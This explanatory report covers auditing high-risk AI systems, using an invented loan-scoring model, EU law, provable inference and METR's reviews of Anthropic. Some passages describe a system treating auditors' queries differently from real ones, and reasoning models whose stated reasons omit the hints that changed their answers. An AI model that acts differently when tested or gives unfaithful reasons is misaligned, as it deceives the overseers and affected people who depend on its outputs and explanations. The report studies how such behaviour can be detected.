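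The two papers differ most sharply on how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the same system that makes decisions about real people.

### Whether the audited model is the one in service

A provider could connect the auditor to a more cautious version of the model than the one it deploys. It could also detect the auditor's queries, from the account that sends them or from an unusual pattern such as 50 applications that differ only in age, and treat them differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

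The two systems can also differ without dishonesty. The supplier may have retrained the model since the audit, the lender may have changed the cut-off, or the software that turns the application form into 300 facts may be a newer version. Four countermeasures can reveal such differences, but each has drawbacks and misses some differences.

**Unannounced queries.** The auditor submits test applications through the ordinary channel, so the provider cannot tell them from real ones. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits of online platforms, in which software impersonates users. This is difficult in lending because an invented applicant has to pass identity and credit checks, while a real volunteer ends up with a credit enquiry on file. The auditor could probably submit a few dozen applications at most, and would see decisions but not scores. If a supplier hosts the model, the lender can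 test it more thoroughly by mixing test applications into its daily traffic. This can expose a supplier that deceives the lender, but not a deception in which the lender takes part.

**Comparison with production logs.** The auditor draws past applications at random from the lender's records, runs them through the audited version and compares the scores. The loan model always gives the same score for the same facts, so any mismatch needs an explanation. If 299 applications in a row match, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the logged scores would differ. The check takes very little computing time, but the auditor has to handle personal data. The log is the weak point, because anyone who swapped the model may also have written the records. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random.

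**Commitments to a model version.** The supplier computes a short digital fingerprint of the model file and publishes it or deposits it with the auditor. Computing it takes less than a second for a file the size of the loan model. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint, so the supplier cannot later pass off another model as the audited one. The fingerprint also has to cover the surrounding software and the cut-off, or the supplier could change how the system reads blank fields without changing the fingerprint. A match shows only that two files are identical, so an auditor still needs a way to know which file produced a given score.

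Cryptography can now prove which model produced an output, though with drawbacks. A user cannot reliably tell from the text alone, because a cheaper model can also write a good answer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that it produced a particular response. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means that it reveals nothing about the model's parameters beyond the truth of the claim.

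*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the prototype's costs. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or word fragment).

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
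| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 18.8 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing power per graphics processor, compared with an unproved answer | About 72 times as much on average, 94 times under the heaviest load |

Proving every answer would be impractical for most services, because each proof takes 72 times the normal computation. But an auditor could pick 299 of a chatbot's 100,000 yearly replies at random, after they were given, and demand proofs for those alone. This would add about a fifth to the year's computing, provided the company had stored what it needs to repeat the calculations. A loan score takes far less computation than a chatbot's reply, so proving one should also take less, although the supplier would need a proof system built for decision trees.

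The proofs are only as reliable as the software that checks them. The developers formally proved that the protocol is sound, but they do not guarantee that their paper, the formal version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand. A valid proof confirms which model made a decision, but it does not show that the model is any good. A model that wrongly refuses half of all creditworthy applicants can still produce valid proofs of those refusals.

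A fingerprint and a log comparison would usually be enough for the loan model, as long as the lender keeps its own copy of the scores. Proofs make more sense when the provider controls both the model and the records, as with a chatbot that runs entirely on its developer's servers.

### What EU authorities can demand

A private auditor sees what the contract allows. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, have legal powers. For a system that a regulated lender uses, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, it can demand different things on different conditions:

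- **Documentation and data.** The provider must give full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as the authority needs them for its tasks. Access can be remote, with security safeguards.
- **Source code.** The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

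On the first day of an investigation, the invented supplier could therefore withhold its code but would have to hand over its training data. Requiring the data before the code is reasonable for a learned model, because the code reveals little. During negotiations over the Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is at least partly right for a model whose decision rule lies in 16,000 fitted numbers.

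Article 74 mentions source code but not parameters, whereas Annex VII expressly lets a notified body see the trained model and its parameters once other means of checking compliance have failed. No notified body assesses lending systems, so a supplier might argue that nobody has a right to the loan model's parameters. The authority has a good reply, because the EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets it demand technical data and access to embedded software when it needs them to assess compliance. It would be better if the Act explicitly gave the authority access to parameters.

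The same general regulation lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections and acquire product samples under a cover identity. The AI Act allows them to use both powers remotely. With these powers, an authority can check much more easily than a private auditor whether the supplier treats known testers differently. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can also ask the authority to organise technical tests if they cannot tell from the documents whether a system broke the law.

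These powers are useful only if the authority has people who can analyse what it receives, and a small team can take a long time to analyse several million loan records.

### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The loan model's training procedure may be worth more to a competitor than the model itself, and Cen and Alur consider such procedures the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. The training data contain the financial histories of people who never agreed to an audit. Anyone who obtains the parameters could also run the same search an honest auditor would, looking for ways to deceive the lender.

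The law recognises these interests. EU authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it and must delete it when they no longer need it. EU data protection law also requires their handling of personal data to be necessary and proportionate. California's privacy law goes further for companies, stating that its rules on risk assessments do not require them to divulge trade secrets.

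Black-box access also carries risk. Someone who can submit unlimited applications and see exact scores could train a fairly good copy of the loan model. The supplier can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or rounding the scores. But if the supplier identifies the auditor to apply the limit, it can also treat the auditor's queries differently, so an independent party should hold the list of test accounts.

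Casper and colleagues propose two ways for auditors to work with a model's internals without taking them away. One is secure remote access, in which the model stays on the supplier's servers and the auditor sends analyses to run there. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to be run on the real ones. An auditor of the loan model could write a program to look for gaps between groups, test it on invented borrowers and receive only the totals for the real ones.

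Remote access is hard to secure because, although sharing a few parameters may be harmless, certain combinations of parameters and intermediate results let an outsider reconstruct the rest. The supplier therefore has good reason to reject some requests, but a dishonest supplier can give the same reason for rejecting inconvenient ones. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling such disputes, which would need an arbitrator who understands the mathematics. The auditor must also trust that the supplier ran the program on the real model and not a substitute.

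On-site review avoids some of this. Auditors examine the whole model at the supplier's premises, on a computer with no outside connection. They can follow up a suspicion at once instead of negotiating each query. This requires more travel and time, but there are precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities.

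The legal safeguards can be modelled on those for financial auditors, who accept confidentiality clauses, follow common professional standards and must avoid conflicts of interest. Regulators can punish those who misuse what they learn. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, because competitors regularly try to hire them. The supplier in the example already lets its engineers see everything, so two auditors under the same obligations would add little to the risk.

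### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Confidentiality also affects people who have no access to the model, because they have to rely on what the auditor is allowed to publish. METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 is one case of this. The two companies in the loan example are much smaller and their risks are different, but the problem of publishing findings based on private evidence is the same.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Even this modest access changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring, because examples left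 out of the public version made it look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

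| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

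The deeper access thus led to the publication that is harder to check. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot judge how well it applies to each redaction. In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed the redactions in an Anthropic report and found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

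METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can use these ranges to judge how fragile the estimate is, but they have no similar way to judge the redacted evidence.

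Access to the private version of a report also revealed how much a true public statement left out. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

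A reader of the public sentence could not have told 1.97 from 1.2. The loan supplier's public claim that it wrongly refuses fewer than 9% of creditworthy applicants has the same defect, because it would be true at both 3% and 8.9%. The difference mattered in Anthropic's case. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

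The terms of the November work allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Without the right to disclose redactions, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

People who cannot see the redacted evidence still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could test whether another team would reach the same conclusions, without Anthropic having to publish anything more. The loan supplier could get a second check more cheaply by letting the authority's experts repeat the private auditor's tests on site and publish whether they agree.

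## What to explain to regulators, developers, operators and affected people

What counts as a good explanation depends on what the reader has to decide. An authority's experts can examine all 500 trees of the invented loan model, but the trees are useless to an applicant the lender has just refused. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability in Context* that an explanation that suits a developer may not suit a user or a banker. For a high-risk system, the audiences that matter most are regulators, developers, operators and affected people.

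| Audience | Decision to make | Explanation that helps | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and assessors | Does the system meet the law for everyone it scores? | Test results and reasons, each linked to a legal requirement | AI Act, Article 11 |
| Developers | Does the model or its data need repair? | Exact contributions, similar training cases, differences between versions | None of their own; the provider's duties require it |
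| Operators who oversee the system | Should I accept this score, overrule it or stop the system? | Main reasons, known weaknesses, facts to check | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
| Affected people | Should I correct my data, contest the decision or change something and reapply? | The data used, the main reasons, a change that would have helped | AI Act, Article 86, and EU data protection law |

In practice, explanations served developers first for a long time. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them for debugging, rather than to the people affected by the models. EU law now gives regulators, operators and affected people their own claims to explanation.

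Take one refusal. Application 48,213 comes from someone with an income of €1,900 a month and debts of €14,000. The loan model estimates a 34% risk of default, compared with 10% for the average applicant, and the lender's software refuses everyone above 25%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the other 298 facts on the form make no difference to this score. (All these figures are invented, as are the notes and the letter below.)

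### Shapley attribution

An attribution method divides a score among the facts that produced it. The best known uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For the loan model, the "winnings" are the difference of 24 percentage points between the average risk and this applicant's.

The software first works out what the model would predict from only some of the facts. To leave out the debts, for example, it keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debts of many other applicants and averages the predictions. This gives four estimates: 10% with neither fact, 16% with income alone, 20% with debts alone and 34% with both. The amount a fact adds depends on when the software includes it, so the method averages over every possible order.

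| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Debts first | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 10 | 14 |

Income therefore contributes 10 points and debts 14, which, added to the baseline of 10, give the score of 34. Separately, income would add only 6 points and debts only 10. The remaining 8 points arise because debts are more dangerous on a low income, and the method splits them equally between the two.

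With n facts, the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the estimate when the model knows only the facts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out fact i. With 300 facts there are far too many sets to try. Software for tree models can take exact shortcuts, while general-purpose versions try a random selection of sets and approximate.

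A contribution is easy to misread as a forecast. For this applicant's income, the model's estimates average 16% over other people's debts, but someone who sees "debts: 14 points" might subtract 14 from 34 and conclude that ordinary debts would lower the risk to 20%, just low enough for a loan. The contributions also explain the difference between this applicant's risk and the average applicant's. The applicant missed approval by only 9 points, and needs another method to learn what would have closed that gap.

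### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation names the smallest feasible change that would have turned the refusal into an approval. Euros of monthly income and euros of debt are not comparable, so the software has to put them on a common scale. One way is to divide each change by how much that fact typically varies among applicants, say €500 for income and €5,000 for debts. The software then looks for the smallest value of

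(change in income / €500) + (change in debts / €5,000)

among the changes that bring the estimated risk down to 25% or less.

| Change | Size | New estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income €200 higher | 0.4 | 30% | Refusal |
| Debts €3,000 lower | 0.6 | 28% | Refusal |
| Debts €4,000 lower | 0.8 | 24% | Approval |
| Income €200 higher and debts €2,500 lower | 0.9 | 24% | Approval |
| Income €500 higher | 1.0 | 23% | Approval |

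The explanation is that the lender would have approved the application if the debts had been €10,000. This explanation depends on the choice of scale. If debts typically varied by only €3,000, the €4,000 reduction would have a size of 1.33, and the smallest change would be the extra €500 of income.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as "feasible". The software should never suggest becoming older or having fewer children, and it should account for changes that occur together. An applicant who pays off €4,000 of debt from savings has €4,000 less in savings afterwards, and if savings are also an input to the model, the new score may be lower than expected.

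### Regulators and assessors

A regulator has to judge how the model treats everyone, and it can learn little about that from one refusal. Article 11, on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". The provider must write it before release and keep it up to date. An authority starts with this documentation and can ask for more if it has the access powers described earlier.

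If the authority looks into the refusal after a complaint, the supplier and the lender might together produce this note:

> Version 4 automatically refused application 48,213. The applicant's estimated risk was 34%, above the cut-off of 25%, which is within the permitted range of 20% to 30%. The average applicant's estimated risk is 10%; this applicant's debts added 14 percentage points and their income added 10. Changing only the applicant's age from 29 to 59 leaves the score at 34%. In the release test, the upper confidence bound for wrongful refusals was 8.6% for all applicants and 8.9% for those under 30, against a limit of 9%. The supplier fixed the limit and the test plan before testing.

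The contributions are the least informative part of the note. Nearly every lender considers debts and income, so the contributions would look much the same for a fair model and an unfair one. This version includes the age check and the results for applicants under 30 because they bear directly on whether the model breaks the law. It leaves out how the applicant could get a loan next time because the authority does not have to decide that.

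### Developers

Developers already have the model, so the AI Act gives them no right to an explanation. Their employer, the provider, needs one all the same, because it has to document how the system works and correct it when it fails. The developers' version of the refusal can be as technical as they like:

> This application scored 34.0%, compared with a baseline of 10.0%, the mean score of 20,000 recent applications. Debts added 14.0 percentage points and income added 10.0, and 8.0 of those 24.0 points come from the interaction between the two. Of 600,000 training loans, 140 went to borrowers with an income below €2,000 and debts above €12,000, and 43 of those borrowers defaulted. The application scored 27% under version 3.

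For the developers, the training data matter more than the contributions. Of the 140 loans, 43 defaulted. That is a rate of 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 39%, so the true rate for such borrowers could be below the lender's cut-off. The rise from 27% to 34% between versions is another reason to investigate. The developers might collect data on more loans of this kind or find out what changed in version 4. This information would not help the applicant and would be of little use to the lender's staff.

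### Operators who oversee the system

The lender's staff review a refusal when the applicant contests it or when the score is close to the cut-off. Most of what they know about the model comes from the supplier. Article 13 (European Commission, *Article 13* page) requires the instructions for use to cover circumstances that may reduce accuracy, as well as the accuracy figures discussed earlier. The supplier must also design the model so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

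The article does less to ensure that individual scores can be explained. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a supplier whose model has no explanation tool could argue that it has nothing to describe. The lender should therefore require such a tool in its contract with the supplier.

Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must reach the deployer in a form that lets these people understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) stresses that this oversight particularly targets risks that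 remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. In lending, the overseer should therefore look for problems that the tests missed.

The Act doesn't require a person to check every refusal. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, 2025), a manual for businesses written for an Austrian ministry, reads Article 14 as requiring only general supervision. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

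For a contested refusal, the reviewer needs something short enough to read and specific enough to check:

> The estimated risk is 34%, above the cut-off of 25%. The main reason is the debts of €14,000, followed by the income of €1,900 a month. The model was trained on few borrowers with this combination, so the estimate is less certain than usual. Check in the credit register that the debts are current and that no repaid loan still appears. You may overrule the refusal. Record your reasons whether or not you do.

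This note gives the reviewer a plain-language warning in place of the interaction and the number of training loans in the developers' note. It also identifies which fact to verify, which the reviewer is better placed to do than any other audience.

### Affected people and the ruling in C-203/22

A refused applicant's strongest right at present comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025).

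A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, she received a score that suggested very good credit standing and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been given "equal weighting". The Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profile behind the refusal. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to CK and a year of other scores produced by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation.

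The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy it, since neither is concise and intelligible. Even if its model is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the company used. Dun & Bradstreet would have had to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the one CK received.

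According to the judgment, a national court could consider it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court of Justice did not make counterfactuals compulsory. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, words the general duty slightly more broadly than the judgment's paragraph on it, saying that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

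The judgment also limits what companies can keep secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The court found that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

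Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

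The two rights complement each other fairly well. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If the lender's software refuses an applicant automatically, the GDPR covers the case. If an employee decides based on the score, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 does, because it doesn't require full automation. According to the Austrian manual, Article 86 applies only if the system's output played more than a subordinate role, and an approved loan would not trigger it.

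Article 86 probably does not help a refused applicant yet. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as it is not among the postponed provisions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. Annex III already lists credit scoring, but an applicant who relied on that alone would have a weak argument, because Article 86 covers "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", not every system listed there.

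The lender's letter could read:

> We have refused your application. Our software estimated a 34% risk that you would not repay the loan, which is above our limit. No employee took part in this decision. The software used the 300 facts in the attached list, which come from your form and the credit register. Your debts of €14,000 counted most, followed by your income of €1,900 a month. If your debts had been €10,000 and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. We cannot promise that a later application will succeed, because our limit and our software may change. You can ask an employee to review the decision if any fact is wrong or if you disagree with the decision.

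The letter includes the applicant's own data because the GDPR separately entitles people to see and correct them, and a typing mistake may be the quickest problem to fix. It omits the contributions in points, the results for other groups and the exact cut-off. Omitting the cut-off is debatable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sentence about income to show that a counterfactual can reveal a bank's proprietary threshold. One letter reveals very little about the loan model, but a broker who collected thousands could work out a lot. If that worries the lender, it has to take the question to the authority or a court and cannot simply leave out the counterfactual.

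Martens and colleagues also distinguish why the system denied applicants credit from why they are not creditworthy, which applicants tend to confuse. The letter gives only the reason for the denial. The model may have used debts as a stand-in for something else, such as an unstable job, in which case paying them off would improve the applicant's score more than it would improve their finances.

### ETSI's documentation profiles

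Companies need a way to produce these versions without writing each from scratch. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from a European standards body, sets out a method for testing AI systems repeatedly during their lives. It organises the records into three parts:

- the conformity specification, which lists the requirements that apply and where they come from
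- the operationalisation specification, which turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds
- the measurement results and evidence, which include a verdict of compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant

Each audience then receives a different selection, known as a documentation profile.

| Audience in the specification | What it receives | In the invented loan case |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider (developer) | All three parts, traceable throughout, with design decisions and version control | Everything from the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" to the test loans |
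| Conformity assessment body | A structured mapping of requirements, test protocols, results and audit logs | The plan and results for the 9% limit on wrongful refusals |
| Regulatory authority | Conformity status, deviations in risk and a mapping to legal requirements | A notice that the bound for applicants under 30 has risen above 9% |
| AI operator | Monitoring dashboards and alerts | A warning that refusals rose sharply this week |
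| End user or affected person | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety | A web page with error rates by age group |

This scheme has the advantage that every version comes from the same records. If a public summary gave a lower error rate than the authority's file, it would contradict its own source, and an auditor could trace both figures to the same test.

However, the profiles describe the system rather than individual decisions. A public summary of fairness cannot satisfy Article 86 or the GDPR, because a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons for that refusal. Dashboards and alerts help an operator notice that something is wrong with the model, but they don't help the operator decide whether a particular application deserved its score. The lender would have to add explanations of individual decisions for both the applicant and the operator. The information ETSI selects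 for authorities is also rather limited for a serious investigation, which would need at least what the assessor receives.

### Checking that an explanation is true

CK's case shows that an explanation can sound reasonable and still appear to contradict the decision. Martens and colleagues call such explanations unfaithful, and give the example of a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use that factor. They list six other faults. For example, an explanation may change from one run to the next, overwhelm the user with detail or give only the convenient reasons.

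Correct software can give unfaithful reasons. Suppose a simpler model uses only debts, predicting a 30% risk when they are high and 10% when they are low. Half of all applicants have high debts, so the average prediction is 20%, but 80% of applicants with low incomes have high debts. An applicant with a low income and high debts scores 30%. Two common versions of the Shapley method explain this score differently because they fill in missing debts differently.

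| How the software fills in missing debts | Estimate from income alone | Income contributes | Debts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
| From applicants with similar incomes | 26% | 3 points | 7 points |

On the last line, income receives 3 points although the model does not use it, because a low income suggests high debts. That can interest an auditor looking for facts that stand in for one another. A letter to the applicant should use the other version, since the law requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. However, that version tests the model on combinations of income and debt that rarely occur in reality, and the model's answers to those may be strange.

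The reasons can also change by chance. Martens and colleagues point out that methods that try a random selection of sets may give different lists of important facts for the same application and model. Fixing the random numbers would hide the problem from applicants without solving it. It would be better to repeat the calculation with more samples until the main reasons stop changing.

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check. The lender changes the debts on application 48,213 to €10,000, runs it through version 4 again and sees whether the model approves it. If the lender tests 299 randomly chosen letters this way and the model approves the changed application every time, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters are false. An outside auditor can run the same test with black-box access.

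A true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked to borrow less. It deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved her loan if she were a man. The bank's letter is accurate, so testing such letters alone would reveal nothing wrong. An auditor therefore needs to generate the full set of changes that reverse a decision, including those nobody could make, and check them for protected characteristics.

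Readable models avoid some of these difficulties. An additive model's curves are the explanation, so there is no separate account that could misstate the model. The supplier still has to choose a baseline and describe the curves in words.

### Whether explanations improve human oversight

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can make an overseer worse at the job. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can combine with automation bias, so that people follow flawed advice while believing they understand it. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this offers limited protection because people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

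*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not loan officers, but the finding suggests that reviewers benefit more from something they can check than from a fluent argument.

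*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, comes closer to the loan case. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The experiment tested oversight in general rather than explanations, but it casts serious doubt on the idea that a reviewer, who like an applicant sees only one decision at a time, will notice bias.

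The lender can find out how its own staff behave. It takes 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, in which the model's recommendation was right 800 times and wrong 200 times, and has comparable groups of staff decide them with and without explanations. The invented results might be:

| | Model alone | Staff without explanations | Staff with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected (of 200) | 0 | 80 | 50 |
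| Right recommendations overruled (of 800) | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 760 | 810 |

Staff who saw the explanations were more accurate overall, as the bottom row shows, because they stopped overruling good recommendations. However, they corrected only 50 of the model's mistakes instead of 80. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lender wants from oversight. If reviewers are there to protect people whom the model treats wrongly, the explanations made them less effective, and readers would not see this from a report that gave only the total.

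The lender should therefore measure both kinds of mistake and, as with any other acceptance criterion, set a minimum for corrected errors before the trial. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own view before they see the score. A certificate from a course on automation bias is much easier to collect, but it shows only that someone attended.

### When a language model gives the reasons

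Bello and colleagues propose using language models to put technical explanations into everyday language for people without expertise. If the lender did this, the model would write the letter from the contributions and the counterfactual. It might add a plausible reason, such as a short time in the current job, that had no effect on the score. Before the letter is sent, software can check every fact and figure in it against the stored explanation. For a letter as standard as a loan refusal, a fixed template would be enough and would carry less risk.

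The problem is harder when the language model itself recommends the decision. It can state its reasons fluently, but those reasons come from the same black box and may not match what produced the recommendation. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

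Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but an auditor can reuse the design. Suppose the lender has a language model read the letters that applicants attach to their forms. The auditor submits 1,000 pairs of letters that are identical except for a surname that suggests a different nationality. If the recommendation changes in 60 pairs, far more often than it does when the same letter is run repeatedly, and the model cites income or debts in all 60, its stated reasons are false in the cases that matter most. Reading those reasons would not reveal the problem, because each one would look sensible on its own.

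Such reasons are also a poor basis for meeting the legal duty. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and a rationale does not provide this if the model might equally have written it for the opposite recommendation. Until a language model passes tests of this kind, the lender would do better to use it to extract facts from the letters, have a person confirm those facts, and leave the score to a model whose explanations the lender can check.

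## Records the operating pipeline must keep

Eight months after the invented lender refused application 48,213, the applicant disputes the decision. The refusal letter named debts of €14,000 as the main reason, but the applicant claims to have repaid €5,000 of them before applying. The lender now uses version 5 of the loan model and a cut-off of 23%, so running the application through today's software would not show what happened. An auditor has to reconstruct the decision from records in six parts of the pipeline. (All details of the case are invented.)

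| Record | What it shows for application 48,213 | Where the lender or supplier keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Debts of €9,000 on the form, €14,000 in the credit register | Application database |
| Preprocessing code | Revision 212, which uses the higher figure when the two differ | Code repository |
| Model version | Version 4, with the fingerprint of its file | Model registry, a catalogue of versions and their files |
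| Threshold | 25% | Configuration store, which holds settings that staff can change without new software |
| Output | 34%, refused at 14:02 on 3 April | Decision log |
| Human action | An employee upheld the refusal on 9 April and gave no reasons | Case-management system |

With these records, the auditor can repeat the decision. Running the form and the data from the register through revision 212 and version 4 gives a score of 34%, which matches the log and the applicant's letter. If the debts are entered as €9,000, the score falls to 22%, and the lender would have approved the loan. The dispute therefore depends on whether the register was out of date, which the auditor can settle only with evidence from outside the pipeline's records, such as a bank statement.

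If the lender had stored only the 300 processed facts, the auditor would see debts of €14,000 and no sign that the form gave another figure. If it had kept no copy of the register's answer, the auditor would have to query the register again and might get a figure that someone has since corrected. The auditor also needs to know which versions of the software libraries the lender had installed, because other versions may round numbers or treat blank fields differently.

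Each entry in the decision log should identify the code revision, model version and cut-off that produced the decision. The time of the decision is a poor substitute because two model versions may be in use at once, for example when a lender tries out a new version on a tenth of its applicants.

Records of human action are the easiest to lose, because the software does not produce them by itself. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough for high-risk work, since many failures come from how people delegate to a system, oversee it and correct it. In this case, the auditor cannot tell whether the employee checked the credit register on 9 April. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would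 name the reviewer and show what that person had the authority to do, what should have triggered an intervention and what happened.

### From the model back to its data and approver

If the applicant also asks why debts count so heavily against them, the auditor has to trace the model's lineage, the recorded chain from a model version back to its data, code and settings. The registry entry for version 4 points to the training run that produced it. The record of that run identifies the code, the settings, the starting value for random numbers and the dataset. Further entries link to the test results and identify the person who approved the release.

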